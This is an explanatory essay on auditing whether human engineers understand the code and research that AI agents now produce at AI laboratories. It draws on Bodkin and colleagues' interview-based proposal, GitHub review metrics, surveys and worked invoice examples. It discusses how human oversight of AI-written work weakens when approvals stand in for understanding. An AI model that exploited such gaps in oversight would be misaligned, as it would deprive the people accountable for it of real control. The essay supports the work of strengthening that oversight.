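# Auditing whether humans understand the systems that AI builds for them

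## What it means to understand a system that AI built

A comprehension audit is an independent examination of whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. This is different from inspecting the work itself or checking its paperwork. Some professions have long examined people in this way. In the United States, for example, nuclear reactor operators and pilots must pass examinations before they may work. The idea is new in AI development, where it has come up because AI systems now write most of the new code at the leading AI laboratories, while human employees remain answerable for that code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) contains the fullest proposal for such audits, which nobody has yet piloted.

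### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and edit code. The 80% figure counts lines that reached production and that the company can trace to Claude. It is probably an underestimate, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more with scripts and experimental code included.

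The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, so the figure overstates the gain in productivity. But quantity still matters for understanding, because an engineer who is responsible for eight times as much code and spends the same hours reading it has an eighth of the time for each line.

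Other laboratories report similar shares. Bodkin and colleagues cite figures of 75% of new code from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and 80% from OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

Much of this code comes from AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. An agent may write a program, run it, read the error message, revise the program and hand part of the job to another agent. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the human staff worked.

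Anthropic has also tried to measure AI's share of research, which includes designing experiments and interpreting results. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) introduced an index that uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level request, and a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). In more than 90% of the work, AI either led or did large portions under close human direction, and it did not reach AL5 in any of the work.

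These research figures are less reliable than the figures for code. Anthropic derived them from internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reported the company's caveats that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks. The definition of "leads" matters more than the exact percentage. It requires a human to supervise and approve the work but, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, not to understand it. A researcher could meet the definition by reading an agent's summary, finding the results plausible and accepting them.

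Some AI laboratory staff say that they or their colleagues now read or understand less of what their models produce. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of model-driven research. He added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore" (quoted by Bodkin and colleagues). Bodkin and colleagues also quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff have no real choice but to have a second instance of the company's GPT-6 Astra model read what the first one produced. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Anthropic published a remark by one of its employees about days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

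The three remarks show that at least some people responsible for this work doubt their own understanding of it, but they are too few to show how common such doubt is. Selsam also wrote his in a statement meant to warn of severe risks from AI.

### Review, approval and audit

Software teams usually expect a person to read new code before merging it into a shared program. An engineer proposes a change by submitting a pull request, which shows others exactly which lines the change adds and removes. In code review, a colleague reads the change, comments on it, perhaps asks for corrections, and approves it. The team then merges it. The approval shows that someone decided to accept the change, but it doesn't show how closely they read it or how much of it they understood.

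Agents strain this arrangement because they produce changes faster than people can read them. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. The company estimated that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This improves safety, but because a machine does the reading, an organization could catch more errors every year while its staff knew less and less about the systems they were running.

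Auditors work outside this process, gathering evidence, comparing it with a stated standard and reporting a conclusion to people who cannot check for themselves, such as a board, a regulator or the public. Outside examiners have begun to work inside AI laboratories. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, assessed how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed information. The assessment covered the pace of research. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for overseeing frontier AI that makes further development depend on evidence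 that the responsible people understand what they are building.

When auditing whether people understand what AI built, the most useful unit is usually what Bodkin and colleagues call a contribution, rather than a single pull request. A contribution is a meaningful piece of work for which people are accountable, such as a finished experiment and its conclusions, a change to the way a model is trained, or the addition of a new dataset. It may involve many pull requests or hundreds of agents running at once. The contributors are the people who directed the work or accepted its results, however much of it AI did. They can reasonably know the code, experiments and decisions that went into making an AI model. They need not be able to explain everything about the model itself, because its behavior emerges from training and nobody can yet trace most of that behavior to causes inside the network.

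### What comprehension is

In "Programming as Theory Building" (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programming is mainly the building of a theory, by which he meant a working grasp of how the program relates to the matters it deals with. People who have this theory can explain the program, justify why its parts are as they are, and modify it sensibly when needs change. The source code and documents are products of the theory and do not fully capture it. Margaret-Anne Storey, a professor of computer science at the University of Victoria, adds in a 2026 essay that one person rarely holds the whole theory, which is spread in fragments across the minds of many developers, sometimes thousands.

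If Naur was right, a complete set of design documents does not prove that anyone understands a system, so an auditor has to find out what people know. But his account gives little help in judging how much of a system someone understands, which matters because almost everyone who works on a program can explain some of it and nobody can explain all of a large one.

Researchers who run experiments on programmers need a definition of understanding that allows for degrees. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) use Wyrich's definition of comprehension as the "degree of accomplishment in inferring the meaning of source code", and they judge it relative to the developer's task. On this view, any question about whether someone understands a program has to specify the task. An engineer may know enough to correct a label on a screen but far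 too little to change how the program stores payments.

As a working definition, comprehension is what a person can correctly explain, predict, diagnose and change about a system, judged relative to a stated task. This combines Naur's abilities with Wyrich's point that comprehension is relative to a task. The definition includes "correctly" because a fluent account of a program can be wrong. It also requires a stated task, since an auditor could otherwise pass or fail almost anybody by choosing easier or harder questions.

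### Four kinds of knowledge about one program

A small program is enough to illustrate what there is to know about a system. One exercise that Oertel and colleagues gave programmers was an invoice calculator, which works out a bill from the customer type and order size. Suppose a company has an agent write such a program with these rules, invented for illustration: business customers get a 10% discount on orders of 1,000 euros or more, private customers get no discount, and everyone pays 20% tax.

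Knowing what the program does means knowing these rules. A clerk who knows them can tell a customer roughly what to expect, and an engineer can learn them from the request given to the agent, without reading the code.

To know how the program calculates a price, one has to know its steps. The program looks up the customer type, compares the order with the threshold, takes off any discount and then adds the tax. The rules left open whether the program compares the threshold with the price before tax or after it. If it uses the price before tax, a business order of 900 euros before tax falls short of the 1,000-euro threshold and the customer pays 1,080 euros. If it uses the price after tax, the same order counts as 1,080 euros, earns the discount and costs 972 euros. An engineer who tried the program on orders of 500 and 2,000 euros would see no difference, because both versions charge 600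 euros for the smaller order and 2,160 for the larger. Only somebody who had followed the steps, or had tried an order just below the threshold, would know which version the company was running.

Understanding a program also includes knowing the reasons for its choices. For example, a program might compare prices before tax with a threshold because the sales contracts quote prices that way. The code doesn't include this reason, so an engineer who knows only the steps might later "simplify" the program by adding the tax first, and break a promise to customers without noticing. If a person wrote the program, somebody once knew the reason. But if an agent wrote it from a loosely worded request, it's possible that only the agent chose between the two comparisons, and the engineer who approved the result may not know there was a choice to make.

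Understanding a program also includes knowing how it fails. Suppose some customer records have no customer type, and the program treats those customers as private. Some businesses then pay too much, but the program doesn't crash or show a warning. When one of them complains, an engineer who knows about this weakness can find the cause in minutes, while one who knows only how the program behaves on complete records may waste time checking the discount rule, which is correct.

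A person can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others, so auditors have to state the task that the understanding is for. Answering a customer's general question requires only the first kind. Adding a third type of customer requires knowing the steps and the reasons, and tracing a wrong bill requires knowing the failures. The same distinctions apply to larger systems in AI research. A researcher may know that a change to training raised a model's test score without knowing what the change did to the data, why the agent chose it over the alternatives, or under what conditions the gain would disappear.

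### Cognitive debt and comprehension debt

Software engineers use a financial metaphor, debt, for a team's loss of this knowledge. Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor to programming in 1992 to describe shipping immature code quickly and having to do extra work later. This is now called technical debt, and it lies in the code. Storey uses "cognitive debt" for a shortfall in the developers' understanding. Even when agents produce code that would be easy to understand, she argues, the people involved may no longer know what the program should do, how it carries out their intentions or how they could change it.

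Storey gives the example of a student team on an entrepreneurship course that had spent the semester adding features quickly. By the seventh or eighth week, the students could not make even simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code at first, but when Storey talked it through with them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were meant to work together.

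Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, uses a near-synonym, "comprehension debt", which he credits to Jason Gorman and defines as the growing gap between what a team knows about its code and what it needs to know to maintain and modify it. The gap can widen even when the code is good and passes all its tests, and it tends to become apparent only when somebody has to make a change. Ahmad studied 621 diary entries by 207 students in a Swedish project course. Some described putting AI-written code into their projects without understanding it, and one had trouble following even its basic syntax when it needed changing. Another avoided the problem by rewriting the AI's code until it made sense before using it. Because the diaries are students' own accounts from a single course, they show how the debt can arise but not how much of it professional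 teams have.

Writers do not use these terms consistently. Oertel and colleagues note that some use "cognitive debt" to mean a general decline in people's mental engagement and skills after long reliance on AI, while others use it to mean missing knowledge of a particular system. Comprehension audits are concerned with that missing knowledge. An auditor has to distinguish the two because an engineer whose skills are intact may still know nothing about a change that an agent made and the engineer approved.

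### What an auditor could examine

An auditor can't observe understanding directly and has to infer it from other evidence, but people who agree that understanding matters disagree about which evidence to use. For the invoice program, the auditor could read the records to see who reviewed the code, for how long and with what comments. The auditor could also ask the responsible engineer to explain why the program compares the threshold with the price before tax, or to predict the bill for a business order of 900 euros before anyone runs the program. A more demanding test would be to plant an error in the code and see whether the engineer finds it without AI help. Or the auditor could test only the program, on the view that customers need correct bills and that an engineer's understanding is at most a means to that end.

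## The case for auditing records, and what records leave out

Auditors in most fields begin with records, and software projects produce many of them. For each contribution, an auditor can usually find the request that started it, the pull requests, the reviewers' comments and approvals, the test results and any design documents. A company may also keep transcripts of what its staff and their AI agents wrote to each other. The auditor can read these records for their content or use them to calculate process metrics, such as the share of changes that a person reviewed.

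### Why records make good evidence

Records remain after the work is done. If an auditor concludes in October that nobody reviewed a change made in March, a second auditor can open the same pull request in December and check. The company can contest the finding by pointing to a review the auditor overlooked. If an interview isn't recorded, the auditor and the engineer may later disagree about what the engineer said, and nobody else can settle it.

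Sampling records also takes little time. A short program can list every change that a team merged without review in the past year. Questioning people takes far longer. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits built around meetings with contributors would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time. Records also don't depend on how well someone speaks. An engineer who is nervous or working in a second language may explain a program badly in a meeting, even though her written review comments clearly show that she knows it well.

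Another advantage is that many records date from the time of the decision. An engineer may have learned last week what she can explain today, but a comment she wrote before the merge can only reflect what she knew then. Bodkin and colleagues rely on this even though their proposal centers on questioning people. Before any meeting, their auditors would search decision records and code history for signs that someone understood the work when it went ahead, and they would treat missing documents as evidence too.

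Review records have some connection with software quality. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study of three open-source projects by McIntosh and colleagues, in which participation in code review predicted the number of defects after release. The study doesn't prove that review prevents defects, because careful teams may both review more and make fewer mistakes. But an auditor can treat low participation as a warning sign in either case.

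### What a management-system certificate covers

Audits against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, rely heavily on records. The standard sets requirements for an organization's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures that govern its AI work. An outside body audits the system and issues a certificate if it meets the requirements.

Anthropic and OpenAI both hold accredited certificates. According to Bodkin and colleagues, these cover model development as well as the finished products, and Anthropic's extends to the research and development that supports its Claude models. Neither company has published its statement of applicability, which lists the controls it applies from the standard, so outsiders cannot see exactly what each certificate covers.

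Suppose a laboratory's procedure requires a named manager to approve every new training dataset. An auditor of the management system would confirm that the procedure exists and look for the manager's approval of each dataset in a recent sample. The auditor might also check what the laboratory did when somebody skipped the step. These checks are useful because a laboratory that can't establish who approved a dataset has a problem, however knowledgeable its staff are. But the laboratory would pass them even if the manager had approved every dataset after reading only an agent's one-paragraph summary.

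Bodkin and colleagues therefore think the standard tests whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand what they are building. They would keep the standard and add comprehension audits. A failed audit would count as a nonconformity, the standard's term for an unmet requirement that the organization has to correct. They also looked at US bank regulators' guidance on managing model risk, a more mature discipline built on documentation and logs of problems. The 2026 revision of that guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing rapidly.

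### How financial auditors rank evidence

Financial auditors have long weighed records against what people tell them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of public companies. Its current standard on evidence, *AS 1105*, covers how auditors obtain evidence, select items to test and respond when they doubt that the evidence is reliable.

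Auditors call asking people questions "inquiry", and they don't accept it as enough on its own. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US membership body for audit firms, warned its members of this in an alert about testing whether managers' reviews of the accounts work. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives auditors only making inquiries as an example of an inadequate response to a risk of fraud.

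Auditors therefore support inquiry with other procedures. Suppose a manager has to compare each month's payments with the bank statement and look into any differences. An auditor can ask her whether she does this, watch her do it, inspect the comparisons she has signed, or redo one of them to see whether the result is the same. Redoing the work, which auditors call reperformance, usually gives the strongest evidence of the four. Auditors also do walkthroughs, in which they follow a single transaction from beginning to end, look at the documents that the staff use and ask probing questions at each step.

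Inspecting records also has weaknesses. The PCAOB warns that a record's reliability depends on its nature and source and, for a company's internal records, on how well the company controls their production. The Center for Audit Quality advises that confirming that someone signed off a review gives "little or no evidence by itself" that the review is effective. The auditor has to examine what the reviewer did to find and investigate significant differences, and what the reviewer concluded. An approved pull request is similarly weak evidence, but it is much stronger if the reviewer also wrote, before the merge, that a business order of 900 euros would fall short of the discount threshold and explained why that was right.

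Inquiry ranks low in financial auditing because it produces testimony about things the auditor can check directly. When the manager confirms that the payments match the bank statement, the auditor can check this without her. In a comprehension audit, the auditor wants to find out what the engineer knows. If the engineer works out unaided what the 900-euro order will cost, and correctly explains why, the auditor sees her use that knowledge. This is more like watching the manager compare the payments with the bank statement than asking her whether she did.

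But an engineer who is asked whether she understands the discount rule, or whether she understood it when she approved the code, can only give testimony. Even a correct explanation now is indirect evidence that she understood the rule then, because she may have learned the code since. The financial auditors' warning about inquiry therefore applies fully to claims of understanding, but much less to demonstrations of it.

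### Why comprehension is harder to verify than paperwork

An auditor can check whether an approval is in the log, but has to infer understanding from a person's answers to particular questions. An engineer who correctly answered five questions about the invoice program might have gotten a sixth wrong.

Records also stay the same when people forget what they once understood. An engineer who approved the program in March may not remember in October why it compares the threshold with the price before tax. If she can't explain it, the auditor can't easily tell whether she forgot the reason or never knew it. The difference matters because if she forgot, the code may only need a better note, but if she never knew, that suggests the team approves work it hasn't understood.

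Storey describes how a team can hold its knowledge in fragments. One engineer may know the sales contracts behind the discount rule, and another the code that applies it. Either would fail an exam on the whole program, although together they could maintain it. An auditor can collect a team's documents in one folder, but to find out what its members jointly know, the auditor must question several of them and work out how their answers fit together.

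Another difficulty is that testing people can change what they know. An engineer who hears that an audit is coming may study the code the night before, and a good question may prompt her to work out something she had never considered. Teams can also tidy their paperwork before an audit, but the code history usually keeps the dates of the changes, so an auditor might notice.

The two kinds of audit also need different auditors. Someone with a checklist and little technical training can confirm that a design document has all its sections and signatures. An auditor judging an explanation has to know the system well enough to recognize a plausible mistake. Bodkin and colleagues would use auditors with the technical knowledge of subject experts and still give them about two weeks to learn the laboratory's systems before a pilot.

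AI has made records weaker evidence that people understand a system. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that programmers who work without AI on unfamiliar code have to understand it before they can do anything substantial with it, so finished work used to be reasonable evidence that its author understood it. He calls this a built-in control gate, and finds it missing when a person reviews an AI-generated change that has already passed the automatic tests. Documents no longer provide that evidence either, because an agent can write an accurate design document, complete with reasons and known weaknesses, and the engineer can file it without reading it.

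Someone who favors auditing records could argue that, because understanding is so hard to measure, an auditor might do better to answer a narrower question reliably, such as whether a qualified person reviewed each change, than to answer the more important question of understanding unreliably. This is a good argument when the records closely reflect whether people understand the system. They probably did when people wrote their own code, since they could seldom finish it without understanding it. When agents write the code, the argument depends on finding records that still reflect understanding.

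### Process metrics as warning signs

Bodkin and colleagues propose five categories of metrics that laboratories could collect for this purpose. "Specification" covers how concrete people's instructions to agents are, and whether people defend or revise those instructions as the work goes on. "Interaction depth" covers how far people probe, question and redirect what an agent is doing, and "inspection" covers how often and how long they look at its output. For "documentation", the auditor would assess how complete and accurate the documents are and how much people revised them. "Review", the traditional category, covers how often and how quickly people review code, and how many comments they make.

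Nobody has piloted these metrics, and most of them require transcripts of people's work with agents, which only the laboratory has. The transcripts could contain better evidence than a log of approvals. If an engineer asked an agent why it compared the threshold with the price before tax, and then told it to keep that comparison because of the sales contracts, the exchange would be good evidence that she understood the choice. But the metrics reduce such exchanges to scores. An engineer who asked an agent twenty questions might have been investigating carefully or lost, and one who asked none might have read the code herself.

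OpenAI and Anthropic already publish figures on how often people intervene in agents' work. Bodkin and colleagues consider these figures the closest existing proxy for understanding, but the figures don't distinguish people who read and corrected the code from people who asked for another attempt because the output was wrong. They also discuss a proposal by Chan and colleagues to look back at known defects and compare how much human and automated review each one received. This comparison could show whether less review lets more errors through, but only after the errors have happened.

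Bodkin and colleagues make modest claims for their metrics. Neither stable nor worsening figures would prove whether people understand the work, and no known threshold separates understanding from a lack of it. Auditors could use the figures to help choose which contributions to examine. The metrics could become more useful if auditors compared them with the results of comprehension audits and found that some predicted failures.

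### Human review in public AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues collected data for only one of the five categories, the review metrics. They studied public code repositories on GitHub, a website where developers share code, from 224 organizations that build AI. They included all public repositories from the 179 organizations that mainly develop AI, but only repositories on AI topics from the other 45, which are larger organizations such as Google and Microsoft. This gave them between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written pull requests, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

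The researchers counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks after it was created. For reviewed pull requests, they also divided the number of comments people left on specific lines of code by the number of lines changed. They reported separately on 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. They believe these accounts use automation to submit their work, but they didn't examine whether AI wrote it.

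| Pull requests | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77–78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Detected AI use | none detected | 71% | none detected | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

People were therefore about as likely to review ordinary pull requests in 2026 as in 2024, but they wrote far fewer comments relative to the amount of code. By June 2026, the comment rate for pull requests with no detected AI use had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level, and the rate for those with detected AI use was 36% of that level. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%.

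The gap in review rates between AI and other pull requests depends on how repositories are weighted. The table counts every pull request equally, so a few very busy repositories can lower a rate. When the researchers averaged across repositories instead, giving more weight to those with more regular contributors, both rates in June 2026 were 78%. The fall for high-volume accounts is also smaller in the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter of the study, where people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' pull requests in June 2026.

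The study also undercounts AI use. The researchers could detect it only from traces, such as a note that a tool adds to the code's history, an account that belongs to an agent, or a telltale name on a branch (a working copy of the code). They found traces in 17% of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026. But some tools leave no trace, and a common way of merging code erases the notes, so the group with no detected AI use must include some AI-written code. This may partly explain why its comment rate fell nearly as far.

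The fall in comments per line, the study's most striking result, is due more to larger pull requests than to fewer comments. The published figures imply that the average reviewed pull request with no detected AI use grew from about 370 changed lines in early 2024 to about 600 in June 2026, while the number of comments on it fell by roughly a quarter, from about 1.5 to 1.1. The line counts also include automatically generated files and code copied from other projects, which reviewers have less reason to read closely.

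Fewer comments need not mean less understanding. The code may have had fewer faults, an automated reviewer may have already raised the obvious points, or colleagues may have discussed the change elsewhere. The study also left out reviewers' overall summaries of a change. Some evidence points the other way. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

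Bodkin and colleagues describe their results as "suggestive of reduced attention", which seems about right. The amount of code has grown much faster than the written discussion of it, so reviewers who once commented every few hundred lines now comment less often. But the study had no way to measure how much of the code they understood. Public projects may also differ from the private work of the leading laboratories.

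### What reviewers report about their own understanding

Reviewers can report in surveys how well they understand code. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe for its *AI Code Review Report 2026*, 325 of whom completed the survey. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

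Because the 82% and the 58% add up to far more than 100%, many respondents who don't follow every detail of the AI-generated code must work where people review nearly all of it. A process metric would give those organizations an excellent score. The survey also suggests that many organizations lack even the records an auditor would want. According to Kerner, 24% of respondents said their organizations track no code review metrics, and only 22% said theirs track defects that reach users. Just 18% thought reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system and how much damage it could do.

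CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, sponsored the survey and benefits if readers conclude that human reviewers can't keep up. The figures are also self-reported, and a reviewer who doesn't understand every detail may understand enough for the task. The wording of the question also matters. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reported a survey by TestMu AI, a software-testing company. In it, 81% admitted they had merged AI-generated code they didn't fully understand, but someone who had done so only once could truthfully answer yes.

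People can also misjudge how well they are doing. Rahman and colleagues describe a 47-person experiment by Perry and colleagues in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. The surveys show that many reviewers know of gaps in their understanding, but they may also have gaps they don't know about.

Rahman and colleagues' own survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries gives a more favorable picture of reviewers. The respondents, who all had experience of AI-written pull requests, answered matched questions about AI-written and human-written changes. For AI-written changes, 55.2% said their own reasoning through the critical cases would be sufficient evidence for approval, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones, and they relied less on test coverage. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with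 19.4% for a human-written one. These answers describe what people believe they do, which may be more careful than what they do when busy. But they also suggest a different reason to doubt the records, because a reviewer who reasons through the critical cases, finds nothing wrong and clicks "approve" may leave exactly the same record as one who skimmed the change.

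## The case for questioning the people responsible

When a careful reviewer and a careless one leave the same record, an auditor can try to tell them apart by asking each about the code. Bodkin and colleagues propose doing this in a structured interview, a planned conversation with the contributors about one piece of their work. They argue that human approval means something only if the person who approves understands the system. The most direct way to check that understanding is to have the person explain the work and answer questions about it.

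In an interview, the auditor can base each question on the last answer, whereas a design document covers only the questions its writer expected. When an engineer says the invoice program compares the discount threshold with the price before tax, the auditor can ask why, and then what would go wrong if somebody changed that.

Reviewers also want someone who can answer for AI-written code. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of respondents named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one. The researchers concluded that reviewers need to know who can back up the claims that come with a change. Interviewing the people responsible for the change tests whether any of them can back up those claims.

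### Before and during the meeting

In the procedure Bodkin and colleagues propose, auditors study a contribution before its contributors hear about the audit. They read the specifications, code, experimental results and development history, and they write an agenda of topics with possible follow-up questions. They may use AI to find and learn the material, but they must know it well enough to run the meeting themselves and defend their opinions. An auditor who worked on the contribution or supervised it has to step aside. If the auditors find good evidence of understanding or little risk at this stage, they can write a short screening report and end the audit there, unless they chose the contribution at random.

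The laboratory then learns of the audit and proposes who will attend. The auditors compare the names with the contribution's history. They can require the attendance of somebody who did an important part of the work, and they can disregard an attendee who had no part in it. The meeting must take place soon, so that contributors don't have time to study what they didn't know. If the laboratory misses the deadline, the auditors record the result as "Unable to Assess", and until the meeting happens, the contribution faces the same restrictions as if it had failed.

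The meeting resembles a thesis defense or a design review, and Bodkin and colleagues suggest a limit of about ninety minutes. The auditors ask open questions about what the contribution does, why it is designed as it is, what it depends on and how it fails. They restate each answer to check that they understood it, then follow up, leaving the agenda whenever an answer suggests a gap. Contributors may use software, including AI assistants, to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or compose answers. They must also say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the contribution.

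Any contributor may answer any question, because the auditors are assessing the team's combined understanding. If nobody in the room knows a topic, the auditors can call in someone who does or arrange a second session. If the person who knew it has left the company, those still building on that person's work have to learn it within a set period. Bodkin and colleagues think two months is reasonable for important systems.

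### Grades, appeals and pauses

The auditors grade understanding in five areas, and Bodkin and colleagues give a rubric for each. The rubrics require deeper knowledge of design, implementation and process than of findings and analysis.

| Area | Contributors pass if they can | Contributors fail if they |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and design | describe the components, how these interact and the main decisions | cannot justify an important decision |
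| Software implementation | explain edge cases and failures, compare the request with the result, and defend the tests | have significant gaps in explaining how the code behaves or why it works |
| Process | explain how and why the work changed, and what they did about unexpected results | cannot explain how they reached a key finding or decision |
| Key findings | show that they know the main findings and where these came from | lack reasonable familiarity with the findings as a whole |
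| Analysis of results | name the anomalies in the record and reason about the limits of the analysis | lack reasonable familiarity with the analysis as a whole |

In every area except software implementation, the rubrics also list "meaningfully incorrect or evasive answers" as grounds for failure.

The overall result of the audit is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass sets a deadline for closing a gap that is in a less critical part or that a departing colleague left behind. A single critical gap, or a pattern of poor understanding in an important part of the work, results in a failure.

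Contributors see a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. If they still disagree, they or their managers can appeal to a review board that oversees the auditors. The board may hear both sides or appoint new auditors. But Bodkin and colleagues want it to rely mainly on what people said at the original meeting, because a second meeting would give the contributors more time to prepare.

If contributors fail the interview, the laboratory has to pause the release of every system that depends on their contribution, including releases for internal testing. The pause continues during an appeal and ends when the auditors have verified that the contributors now understand the work. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its authorization to release anything and may also have to withdraw earlier releases. Without these penalties, a laboratory could ignore a failed interview and continue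 with its releases.

The penalties fall on the organization, and Bodkin and colleagues would forbid managers to discipline anyone for a failed audit or count it in a performance review. This is partly a response to the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person blamed for a system they could neither understand nor control. Bodkin and colleagues answer that contributors are supposed to understand and control what they contribute, and that they share the responsibility as a team. The rules would help, but an engineer whose answer delays a release may still expect her colleagues to hold it against her.

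### Explaining a change

An auditor can use the same approach on a single change, in what may be called an explain-the-change challenge. In an invented example, the company with the invoice program decides that schools should get the same discount as businesses. An engineer passes the request to an agent, which adds "school" as a third customer type, and she approves the result. A few weeks later, an auditor asks her about the change.

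| Question | A recited answer | An answer that shows understanding |
|---|---|---|
| What does the change do? | "It adds support for schools." | "A school that orders 1,500 euros of goods now pays 1,620 with tax. It used to pay 1,800." |
| What did you ask for, and what did you get? | "I asked for a school discount, and the agent implemented it." | "I asked for all schools to get it. The agent added a customer type but left alone the schools we had already entered as private customers." |
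| Which alternatives did you reject? | "This was the cleanest approach." | "We could have entered schools as businesses and written no code, but then our sales reports would count them as businesses." |
| What depends on it? | "The billing system." | "The monthly report groups sales by customer type, so it needed a new row. Otherwise it would have left the schools out." |
| How does it fail? | "It handles errors well." | "A school that we still list as private pays the full price, and nobody gets a warning." |

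The recited answers may be true, but anyone could give them after reading the title of the pull request. The other answers contain claims that the auditor can check in the code, the customer records or a bill. They also connect the change to things outside it, such as the sales reports, which the engineer could not have learned about from the changed lines alone.

The question about alternatives is the hardest to answer when an agent wrote the code. The engineer may have to admit that the agent chose the design and that she never considered another. That admission is useful to the auditor because it reveals a decision that no person at the company made.

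An engineer could also memorize the better answers, perhaps from notes that the agent wrote, so the auditor needs a follow-up that the notes don't cover. For example, the auditor could ask the engineer how she would find the schools that are still paying full price. If she knows the system, she might reply that nothing in the records marks these customers as schools, so she would search their names for words like "school" and "college" and have a colleague check the list. If she has only memorized that some schools pay too much, she will probably have to think about the records for the first time, and the auditor is likely to notice.

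### Two invented audits

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate their rubrics with two fictional audits, which an AI model, Claude Fable, drafted and the researchers edited. The audits show where the researchers would draw the line between passing and failing, but they are not evidence of how real audits would go.

One audit examined a program that runs many fine-tuning experiments (further training of an existing model), scores the resulting models, and automatically sends the best one to a queue that other teams use. Agents wrote about 70% of its code in six weeks. People reviewed every pull request and the automatic tests passed, but the auditors noticed that the five-person team was merging three times as much code as before while review comments per line fell.

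At the meeting, the team lead clearly explains that the program combines several measures into one score because separate thresholds had held up too many experiments. The auditor asks what happens to an experiment that stops early, and the lead replies that the program would exclude it from the ranking. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague opens the code and finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed experiments. An unfinished experiment could therefore win because of scores it never earned, and the lead doesn't know whether this has happened.

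The team passes on architecture but fails on implementation, so it fails the audit. The program may not send any more models to the queue until the team has checked the earlier ones, corrected the scoring and shown that it understands the code. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the gap emerged only on the second follow-up and conclude that auditors shouldn't work from a fixed questionnaire. Asking to see the code mattered at least as much, because the lead's wrong answer was as clear and confident as his right ones.

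The other audit concerns an evaluation report on a model nearly ready for release. The logs show that a three-person team ran one set of tests twice, and that the score on a reasoning benchmark swung by six points in the first run. The engineer responsible gives three possible causes: a bug in the order the program loaded the data, competition for computing resources on a shared cluster, or random variation. He repeated the tests on a reserved machine with a new random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The score was normal, and he reported it.

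He says openly he doesn't know which cause was correct. Finding out would have taken about two days, the report was due that week, and his lead agreed to leave it. He argues that the reported numbers don't depend on the answer. But when the auditor asks him to justify excluding the first run, he can't, and he then discovers he never entered the problem in the bug tracker.

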